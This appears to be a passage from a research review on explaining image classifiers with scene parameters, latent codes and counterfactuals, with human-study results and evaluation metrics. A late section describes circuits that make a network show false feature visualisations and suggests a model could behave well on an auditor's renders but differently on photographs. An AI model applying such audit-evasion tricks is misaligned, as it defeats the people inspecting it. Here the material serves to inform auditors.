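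Esfahani and colleagues tested three vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, after training a small set of added weights on the task. On the standard test, the scores for naming the violation were 64.0% for LLaVA-1.5, 66.0% for InternVL3.5 and 67.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. They report the other two tests only for LLaVA-1.5, an older model:

| LLaVA-1.5 or people | Detecting a violation (%) | Naming its type (%) | Overlap with the correct box (%) |
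|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.8 | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| Appearance test | 86.7 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Construction test | 77.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| People, standard test | 96.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 |

The first two columns are macro-F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and weight every category equally. Accuracy would be misleading because a model that always predicted "violation" would be right 90.9% of the time.

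The score for naming the violation fell by 11.6 points when the scenes looked different and by 23.2 when only the method of making the violations changed. The second drop is much larger than the statistical uncertainty, which was at most 2.6 points either way for each score. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that LLaVA-1.5 learned something useful about the physical categories but also relied heavily on traces of how the violations were made.

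However, the new construction methods may also produce violations that are harder to see. Human scores are available only for the standard test, so they can't rule this out. If a second copy of the model, trained on the new methods, did well on the construction test, the images themselves wouldn't be the problem.

In an earlier pilot, LLaVA-1.5 may also have relied on shortcuts. It recognised missing contact shadows, the dark areas where an object touches the floor, almost perfectly (F1 score of 0.99), but scored only 0.54 on missing reflections. Esfahani and colleagues warn that removing a contact shadow can leave a bright rim, and the model may have detected that rim instead of the missing shadow. Some of its other errors had more to do with the labels than with physics, because it completely confused two pairs of very similar categories.

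They also tested LLaVA-1.5 on PICABench, a separate set of edited images with its own questions. After training only on renders, the model answered 38.6% of the questions correctly. Adding 20,000 edited images to the training data raised this to 49.1%.

The benchmark measures how well models trained on renders perform on other images. Explanations with scene parameters usually involve the reverse, testing a model trained on photographs with renders, so the 23-point drop doesn't estimate the error in such explanations. But making the same change in two ways can also help check these explanations. To test whether a classifier depends on a chair's shadow, the user could set the renderer to let the lamp's light pass through the chair, or paste in the floor from a render without the chair. If the score changes by a similar amount both ways, the shadow is the likely cause. If not, the classifier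 may be responding to the edges of the pasted area.

### Controlling a GAN with shapes and textures

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to combine a learned generator, which makes realistic images, with physical controls. The controls are useful for explanations only if something makes the generator follow them. Zhang and colleagues used the rasteriser DIB-R to give a StyleGAN such controls:

1. They found that the codes in StyleGAN's first four layers control the viewpoint. Keeping these fixed and changing the rest produces different cars from the same direction, and doing the reverse shows one car from many directions. Labelling the chosen viewpoints took about a minute.
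2. They trained a network to estimate a mesh and a texture from each picture. DIB-R rendered the estimates, and the training reduced the difference from StyleGAN's pictures.
3. They trained a second network to convert a viewpoint, mesh, texture and background into a StyleGAN code.
4. They adjusted StyleGAN itself. The estimating network measured the shape and texture in each new picture, and the training penalised any difference from the requested ones.

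The viewpoint and the mesh keep a physical meaning because DIB-R has to use them to reproduce the same car from several directions. The penalty in the last step pushes StyleGAN to match the requested shape but doesn't guarantee a match, since the network that measures the pictures can make mistakes. If that network consistently misestimates roof height, StyleGAN can learn to draw roofs with the same error.

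The texture has a weaker physical meaning. Zhang and colleagues left out lighting because DIB-R estimated it poorly for realistic images, so the texture or the shape has to account for any shading in a picture. A dark texture may come from dark paint or weak light. Changing the texture also changed the background slightly. This system would suit a study of how a car classifier responds to shape or viewpoint, but not one that compares the effects of paint and lighting.

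### Position codes without a guarantee

*RELATE* (Ehrhardt, Groth and colleagues, 2020) trained a generator on unlabelled images of several objects, without a physical renderer. Each object has a code for its appearance and a pair of numbers for its position, which shift the object's features on a grid. A correction network then adjusts the positions, for example to keep objects from overlapping, and a final network turns the grid into an image.

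Only the two position numbers are meant to have a physical interpretation, and Ehrhardt and colleagues admit that the structure of the code doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. A generator could ignore the position numbers and draw every object as part of the background. To discourage this, they generate pictures with a single object, train another network to locate it, and penalize the generator when the located position differs from the one in the code.

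This penalty was necessary in a test with two balls rolling in a bowl. Without it, the generator put everything into the background code. Removing the step that adds each correction to a random starting position also left some balls in the background. Only the full model separated both balls from the bowl.

They also checked the meaning of the codes directly by removing one object at a time and finding where the picture changed most. For stacks of blocks, the median distance between that place and the position code was 17 for RELATE and 272 for BlockGAN2D, a similar generator without the correction network or the position penalty. On four of the six datasets, the two models' distances were nearly the same. The same check would be useful for any latent code used as a physical position.

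A good score on this check doesn't rule out errors. When Ehrhardt and colleagues moved cars towards the bottom of a traffic picture, one car disappeared and then reappeared at the edge. Cars nearer the camera should look larger, but the basic model gave every object a window of the same size. The code therefore represents a car's position in the picture rather than on the road, and changing it can also damage the car's appearance. A version that adjusts each object's size reduced the problem. If a detector misses the moved car, the user should check whether the car is still in the picture.

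### Editing a CT scan with Gaussians

Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, created counterfactual explanations for Sybil, a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one CT scan. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections of the body. COGENT first represents the scan with Gaussians, soft-edged blobs that each have a position, size, orientation, opacity and grey level. It keeps only the Gaussians inside a mask that marks the tumour, renders the slices, and carries the gradient of Sybil's output back to the selected parameters. Each step is

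$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\theta - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ keeps each parameter within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ either raises Sybil's risk output or moves it towards a chosen value. At the end, COGENT marks the 10% of Gaussians that changed most. In a test with ten steps, the average change in the predicted probability was 0.38 percentage points per step for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 4.77 for $\varepsilon = 4$, so the largest edits moved it by about 48 points in total.

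The areas COGENT marked overlapped better with the tumours, scoring 0.284 compared with 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.070 for a plain gradient map. But COGENT edited only Gaussians inside the tumour mask, while the other methods could mark any part of the scan, so the mask may account for much of the advantage. The experiment can't show that Sybil relies on the tumour rather than on something elsewhere in the lungs. A fair test would let COGENT edit Gaussians throughout the lungs.

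Ranking the Gaussians by how far they moved can also misrepresent their importance, because the update uses only the gradient's sign. Parameters with gradients of 0.001 and 10 move equally far in one step. The search also begins by shifting each parameter by a random amount of up to $\varepsilon$, so a parameter with no effect on Sybil ends up on average $\varepsilon/2$ from its original value. Restoring the marked Gaussians one at a time and rerunning Sybil would give a better measure of their importance.

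An experienced radiologist compared the scans before and after editing and judged the disease milder in 40% of cases, about the same in 40% and worse in 20%. Rząsa and colleagues consider this support for the method, but they don't report the number of cases or separate the edits that raised the predicted risk from those that lowered it. If all the edits were meant to lower the predicted risk, 60% of them did so without making the disease look milder, which would suggest adversarial changes.

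### Is a Gaussian a physical quantity?

The grey level at a point in a CT scan is a physical measurement of how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. COGENT takes its Gaussians from *MedGS*, in which Marzol, Kolton and colleagues (2025) fit them to the finished slices much as one would to the frames of a video. A Gaussian's centre can shift along a curve from slice to slice. Marzol and colleagues distinguish this fitting from reconstructing a scan from X-ray projections, and they describe the results as structural estimates rather than direct measurements of tissue.

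A single Gaussian's opacity and grey level are ambiguous in the same way as reflectance and light. Against a black background, an opacity of 0.8 with a grey level of 0.5 looks the same as an opacity of 0.4 with a grey level of 1.0. Neighbouring Gaussians also overlap, so one can darken while another lightens with almost no change to the scan. The fitting does not force each Gaussian to correspond to one nodule or one type of tissue.

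A Gaussian in COGENT is therefore localised, but its opacity and grey level are not themselves physical quantities. Other methods come closer, such as 3DGR-CT, which fits Gaussians to X-ray projections to recover the density at each point (*Medical Scene Reconstruction and Segmentation based on 3D Gaussian Representation*, 2025). A COGENT user could still get a physical description by measuring the edited scan instead of the Gaussians. A statement such as "Sybil's predicted risk fell when the nodule shrank from 9 to 6 millimetres" would be much easier to check than a list of changed opacities.

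### Tracing light in a latent space

*Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* joins the two routes more closely, by tracing light through a 3D scene and producing a latent code instead of an image. The code belongs to the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which compresses an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with three colour values each into a grid of 128 by 128 points with 16 values each. These values partly resemble shading, but they can be negative, and a shadow can have a higher value than the lit area around it. Ordinary light can't behave this way, so the method changes the rendering equation to

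$$\tilde I = \tilde I^{\,e} + \tilde I^{\,a} + \tilde I^{\,c}$$

The term $\tilde I^{\,e}$ is ordinary light transport, except that lamps and most surfaces can have negative values. $\tilde I^{\,a}$ gives each object a constant value that doesn't depend on the light, and $\tilde I^{\,c}$ adds a separate value for shadows. A differentiable renderer adjusts all these values until the result matches the code of one ordinary render. A small neural network, the refiner, then corrects the remaining errors, mostly at edges.

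To test the method, the paper moves the camera, an object or a lamp and compares the decoded image with a correct render. For a moving lamp, the LPIPS differences were as follows, with lower values for more similar images:

| Scene | Signed light only | With constant term | With shadow term | With refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell box (a simple test room) | 0.519 | 0.209 | 0.191 | 0.013 |
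| Lamp | 0.504 | 0.292 | 0.253 | 0.086 |
| Living room | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.266 | 0.064 |

The positions of the camera, objects and lamps keep their physical meaning because the program traces light through the actual geometry. Reflectance and lamp power no longer describe physical quantities, because each becomes a list of 16 numbers fitted to the autoencoder. For example, a lamp might have a value of −0.3 in one channel, but a real lamp can't emit a negative amount of light.

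The refiner also makes the results harder to interpret physically. It removed 66% to 93% of the difference that remained after the shadow term, but it was trained on a single view of each scene, and its errors grew as the scene moved away from that view. If a classifier's score changed after a lamp moved, part of the change could come from the refiner. Comparing the result with an ordinary render would show whether it did.

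The paper uses the method to edit scenes, such as turning a teapot blue from a text prompt, and not to explain classifiers. Producing latent codes this way was 42 to 84 times faster than rendering an image and encoding it, but decoding them into images made the whole process 6 to 35 times slower than ordinary path tracing. The method would therefore offer no gain in speed for a classifier that takes ordinary images. It also assumes that the geometry, material types, lamp positions and camera are known, so a user with only a photograph would need to estimate them first.

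## Judging whether an explanation improves understanding

People can find an explanation convincing without getting any better at anticipating what the model will do. "More understanding" is easier to assess as four separate tests:

1. Prediction: after studying the explanation, can a person predict the model's response to a new input?
2. Isolation: does changing the named factor alone change the output?
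3. Real images: does the finding hold for photographs as well as for synthetic pictures?
4. Repair: does the explanation help someone fix the model?

An explanation can pass one test and fail another. A finding about the chrome wall in the dining room may pass the isolation test without helping anyone predict how ResNet-50 will label a different room. Retraining on Jain and colleagues' counterexamples improved a classifier, but nobody had to understand its original errors to do this.

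### The case for physical quantities

Physical quantities have units, so other people can check claims that use them. If a classifier stops recognising a chair when the lamp drops below 20 degrees of elevation, anyone with a chair, a lamp and a camera can test this. A claim about moving three units along a StyleGAN coordinate can't be interpreted without that particular generator.

An experimenter can also vary physical quantities one at a time, as the isolation test requires, whereas changing one latent coordinate may alter several properties. Galella and colleagues could compare 20 classifiers because physical quantities such as camera distance mean the same thing for every model. StylEx trains a new generator for each classifier, so its coordinates for one classifier don't correspond to those for another.

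Someone who prefers latent codes has a reply to each point. A general-purpose generator such as Stable Diffusion gives every classifier the same coordinates too. Units don't make changes comparable either. Beresna and Fiume point out that equal steps have very different effects on diffuse reflectance and on the index of refraction, $\eta$, which determines how strongly a smooth surface such as glass reflects. For light that arrives head-on, the reflected fraction is

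$$\left(\frac{\eta-1}{\eta+1}\right)^2$$

Raising $\eta$ from 1.0 to 1.1 adds 0.2 percentage points of reflection, while raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 adds 1.3.

One physical change can have several visible effects. Moving a lamp alters shading, highlights and shadows together, so changing only the lamp doesn't show which of these the classifier responds to. A renderer can often separate the effects, for example by removing only a chair's shadow. A latent code offers no equally direct way to do this, so the ability to isolate individual effects is the best argument for scene parameters.

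### The case against them

A classifier may compute nothing that corresponds to roughness or lamp height, but its score still has a derivative with respect to roughness whenever roughness changes pixels that affect the score. Beresna and Fiume contrast the opaque weights of a neural network with image formation, where each dependency has a physical interpretation. The gradient of a classifier's score with respect to a scene parameter passes through both image formation and the network, so it still depends on the opaque weights.

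An explanation of a classifier's behaviour doesn't need a matching quantity inside the network. "The score falls when a shadow covers the seat" can be true whatever the network computes. But such an explanation can still lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the classifier responds to a dark stripe on the floor, and the stripe is a shadow in every scene tested. Someone who has learned that "shadows matter" will expect a painted stripe to have no effect, but the classifier will give the same answer if the pixels are the same. A good prediction test therefore includes images in which the same appearance has a different cause.

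Learned codes may themselves contain some physics, since *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* reproduced part of an autoencoder's codes using light transport. This is weak evidence about classifiers, because a classifier can discard most of the picture that an autoencoder has to reconstruct.

The second objection is that a list of 48,000 vertex coordinates is no easier to read than a latent code, and even a short list of materials can be hard to use. Beresna and Fiume found that bar charts of their gradients were difficult to interpret without the room's layout, so they coloured the picture of the room instead. Grouping vertices into quantities such as seat height makes a list of coordinates readable. Someone has to choose the groups, just as someone has to name a latent edit, but the experimenter chooses seat height before seeing the result, so the classifier's response can contradict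 the experimenter's expectation.

Many relevant attributes, such as age and dog breed, also have no scene parameter, so a learned generator suits them better. The objection is weak for questions about lighting, pose or material, which already have scene parameters.

### Can people predict the model?

The best evidence from human studies about synthesised explanations comes from feature visualisations, pictures that strongly activate one unit of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), ten people studied reference images for units of Inception V1, an older classifier. The references were either synthetic pictures or photographs, nine that activated the unit strongly and nine weakly. Participants then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated the unit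 more.

Photographs from opposite ends of a unit's activation range may differ in almost every way, so participants can choose correctly from a general resemblance to the reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took one photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different part of it in each of two copies. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the picture mattered. The experiment used 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers.

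| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs: correct answers (%) | Choosing between two covered copies: correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50 | 60 ± 3 |
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4 | 67 ± 4 |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2 | 66 to 67 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tasks, and the ranges are plus or minus two standard errors. Synthetic pictures helped in both tasks, but photographs helped at least as much. In the first task, people who saw photographs also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

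The benefit in the second task is small. Someone who always picks the copy that leaves the main object more visible is right 63% of the time without knowing anything about the unit. People shown synthetic pictures scored only four points higher. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result, since the two researchers, who designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers.

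When Borowski and colleagues repeated their comparison with 23 people, the gap widened, with accuracy at 72% for synthetic pictures and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants, so a study of explanations may not need specialists. In the first experiment, choosing especially clear units by hand, as Elumalai and colleagues did for V4, made no significant difference to accuracy.

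Given these results, any synthesised explanation, including a rendered shape, should help people more than a few photographs that activate the same unit, because the photographs take far less work to find.

Newer visualisations look better, but studies often don't compare them with photographs alone. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts a picture until the activations it produces are distributed like those for 50 real images. In a choice task with 42 people, participants answered 95.2% of questions about inner units correctly with VITAL, against 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the usual wave-based method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, so VITAL probably led MACO by eight answers. No group saw only photographs. VITAL takes its statistics from real images, so its pictures may help partly because they resemble photographs that activate the unit.

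In another part of the VITAL evaluation, 58 people described pictures without seeing the class name. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the correct class than descriptions of pictures from MACO or DeepInversion, another visualisation method. This test is better than asking whether a picture fits a given name, because the name suggests the answer. But recognising a picture of an espresso doesn't enable people to predict when the classifier will mistake something else for an espresso.

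### Better designs for human studies

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a more direct test of prediction with 1,150 crowd workers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One condition used uninformative explanations as a control, in case adding any picture makes people pay more attention. People shown these explanations predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than people shown no explanation.

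*VisionLogic* (2025) has a similar design, with a control group that sees no explanations. Participants are told to predict the model's answer even when they think it is wrong. This matters because people can predict an accurate classifier's answers on ordinary photographs just by naming the object. Images that the classifier gets wrong are a much better test of whether people understand it.

The form of an explanation can matter as much as its content. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested importance scores, single counterfactuals and counterfactual intervals against no explanation, using lists of feature values instead of images. Only the intervals significantly improved both understanding and trust. That doesn't prove single counterfactuals useless, and the result may not carry over to images. If it does, it favours scene parameters, because varying a parameter gives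 an interval directly, and an interval such as "the label stays the same for roughness between 0.05 and 0.2" is more informative than one edited picture.

An interactive display would let users run such sweeps themselves. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 participants could change an attribute of a bird and see the image and the predicted species update. The explanations were mock-ups, so the study is evidence about the interface but not about whether people learned something true about a real classifier.

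Other studies collect ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals, shown as tables, for qualities such as accuracy and satisfaction. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers judged whether a generated image matched the part of a photograph that a classifier had used, for example in colour, shape or material. Neither rating measures whether people can predict what a model will do. In a second *DEXTER* task, participants rated written reports about a classifier trained with a gender bias and one trained without it. This task comes closer to testing understanding because the researchers knew what the reports should reveal.

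### When a visualisation is misleading

A visualisation can be easy to understand and still misrepresent what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to Inception V1. The circuit's output unit copies a feather detector when the network receives a photograph and a doughnut detector when it receives a feature visualisation. A classifier inside the circuit distinguishes the two kinds of input with 99.49% accuracy.

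Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that visualising a unit that responds to feathers in photographs produces a picture of a doughnut. They gave every unit in the last layer a false visualisation this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also manipulated a ResNet-50's visualisations without such a classifier, by adding units that stay inactive for photographs but switch on at the much higher activations that visualisations reach. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, while the network's accuracy did not change.

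Few networks contain deliberate tricks, so they also checked an ordinary Inception V1. At each layer, they compared the activations for a class's visualisation with those for photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the network, the two were about as dissimilar as photographs of different classes, and they became more similar only in later layers. The network therefore processes a visualisation of a cat largely differently from a photograph of one, even though both lead to the "cat" output. This evidence covers one network and one visualisation method, but the check is easy to repeat.

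The last part of their argument is mathematical. A visualisation shows roughly which inputs give a unit's highest response, and sometimes its lowest. Suppose two units both respond with 0 to picture A and 1 to picture B, their lowest and highest values, but one responds to picture C with 0.1 and the other with 0.9. Their visualisations would be identical, so nobody could use them to predict either unit's response to C.

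Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem affects neural networks in general. Someone who knows only a function's highest and lowest points can always guess the midpoint, $(f_{\max}+f_{\min})/2$, and be wrong by at most half the range. No other way of using those points guarantees a smaller error unless the user knows a lot more about the function. This limit on guarantees doesn't contradict the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured, because visualisations can help with many real units and still fail badly for some.

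### Does the argument apply to rendered scenes?

The theorem applies to any scene optimised to maximise a unit's response. Writing the response as $F(R(\theta))$ instead of $F(I)$ changes the inputs but doesn't make the maximum more informative. For unit 521 of the V4 model, the optimised shape alone guarantees little about the response to other shapes. The later tests with different rotations and lamp positions are more useful because they measure the response away from the maximum.

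A sweep avoids the theorem by measuring the response at many points, but predicting what happens between them still takes an assumption. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of a parameter and the measurements are $h$ apart, using the nearest measurement gives an error of at most

$$\frac{L\,h}{2}$$

With $L = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, that is 0.1. A useful value of $L$ is rarely available for a large network, so it makes sense to measure more finely where the score changes quickly.

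The fooling circuit would probably work with renders too, because it only has to detect which kind of image it has received, and a grey object floating in front of a panorama is easy to identify as a render. A company could in principle build a model that behaves well on an auditor's renders and differently on photographs. Realistic path-traced scenes would be harder to distinguish from photographs, but only tests on photographs can rule out such a difference in behaviour.

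The similarity check needs no change. For each layer, let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average similarity between photographs of one class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{render}}$ the average between renders and photographs of the same class. The normalised similarity is

$$\frac{s_{\text{render}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

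If photographs of chairs have a similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.2 to photographs of other classes, a rendered chair with a similarity of 0.3 to the chair photographs scores only 0.25, because 0.3 is a quarter of the way from 0.2 to 0.6. A score this low means the network processes the render quite differently from a photograph, even if it labels both "folding chair". That is a good reason to distrust the explanation, although a high score wouldn't prove it right.

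### Measuring the quality of counterfactuals

Human studies are slow, so researchers also use automatic measures. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) start from three requirements that Swartout and Moore proposed in 1993 for explanations of expert systems. Fidelity means the explanation describes what the model really does, understandability means a person can take it in, and sufficiency means it contains enough information to act on.

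The flip rate is the share of attempts that change the classifier's label. The remaining measures apply only to successful attempts. For fidelity, Bender and colleagues use the non-adversarial rate, as Zeid and Bender did for SCE-LITE-HQ. For understandability, they use sparsity. If $\Delta$ lists how much each attribute changed,

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{avg}|\Delta|}{\max|\Delta|}$$

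where the average leaves out the largest change. Changes of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.875, and three equal changes give 0. For sufficiency, they generate two counterfactuals for the same image and compute

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_2\rVert}$$

This is 0 if both change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if one changes only the hair colour and the other only the beard.

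Repair has its own measure, the gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}$$

Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% removes half of the errors, so the gain is 0.5. Bender and colleagues compute the gain on test data that lacks the false link they planted in the training data.

Their simplest dataset shows why no single measure is enough. Each picture contains a square, and the pictures vary only in the square's brightness, the background's brightness, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The classifier was supposed to classify the square but had learned to use the background. All values in the table are percentages. SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method.

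| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 92.0 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 1.6 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |

ACE has the best scores for fidelity and sparsity, but it changed the label in only 3.4% of attempts and did nothing to repair the classifier. Reporting quality scores without the flip rate could therefore make it look like the best method. SCE's advantage is much smaller on harder data. On Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node images, SCE's gain was 22.0%, compared with 16.3% for FastDiME.

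Diversity matters less for repair than it might appear from the table. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE's mechanism for producing different counterfactuals with simple random variation, diversity fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. This classifier had one main flaw, so one good counterfactual may have been enough to repair it. A classifier with several flaws would be a better test of whether diversity helps.

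The gain comes from a simulated user who already knows the correct answers. Bender and colleagues see this as an advantage because such a user can't favour explanations that merely match expectations. The gain shows that the counterfactuals contain the information needed for a repair, but a person might not notice that information or know how to use it.

Most of these measures would also work for explanations with scene parameters. Sparsity might be easier to compute, since the renderer already has a list of what changed and no second network has to estimate attributes. The user would first have to scale each parameter by its range and group the vertices. Without grouping, raising a seat by two centimetres would count as thousands of separate changes.

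### The missing comparison

A search of preprints found no controlled comparison of physical and latent explanations of the same model. The claim that scene parameters improve understanding more than latent codes therefore rests on arguments and indirect evidence.

Researchers could make such a comparison by training a classifier on pictures with two planted spurious correlations, one involving a physical quantity such as lamp direction and the other an attribute without a simple parameter, such as the style of a chair. One group of participants would study explanations with scene parameters, and another would study latent counterfactuals. One control group would see ordinary photographs with the classifier's answers, and a second would see uninformative explanations. All participants would then predict the classifier's answers for new images, including some it gets wrong. These images would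 include photographs, because testing only on renders would favour participants who had studied renders.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. If one group is right 65% of the time and another 75%, about 325 independent answers per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Answers from the same person tend to be related, so the researchers would need more answers than this, but still far fewer than the 1,150 participants in *Sparks of Explainability* could provide.

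### A checklist for assessors

- Does the explanation name a factor, the range over which it varied and the output that changed?
- Did the researchers change that factor alone, and compare the effect with that of an irrelevant change?
- Did they run the original model on the final images, rather than a smoothed copy?
- How many attempts failed, and do the quality scores leave them out?
- If the claim is that a model treats two scenes as the same, how different are the scenes, and how similar are unrelated ones?
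- Does the effect also appear in photographs, and does the model process the synthetic images much as it processes photographs?
- Can people predict the model's answers to new images, including its errors, better than people who saw only example photographs?
- If the explanation led to a repair, did accuracy rise on data without the false link, and did a person or a simulated user choose the changes?
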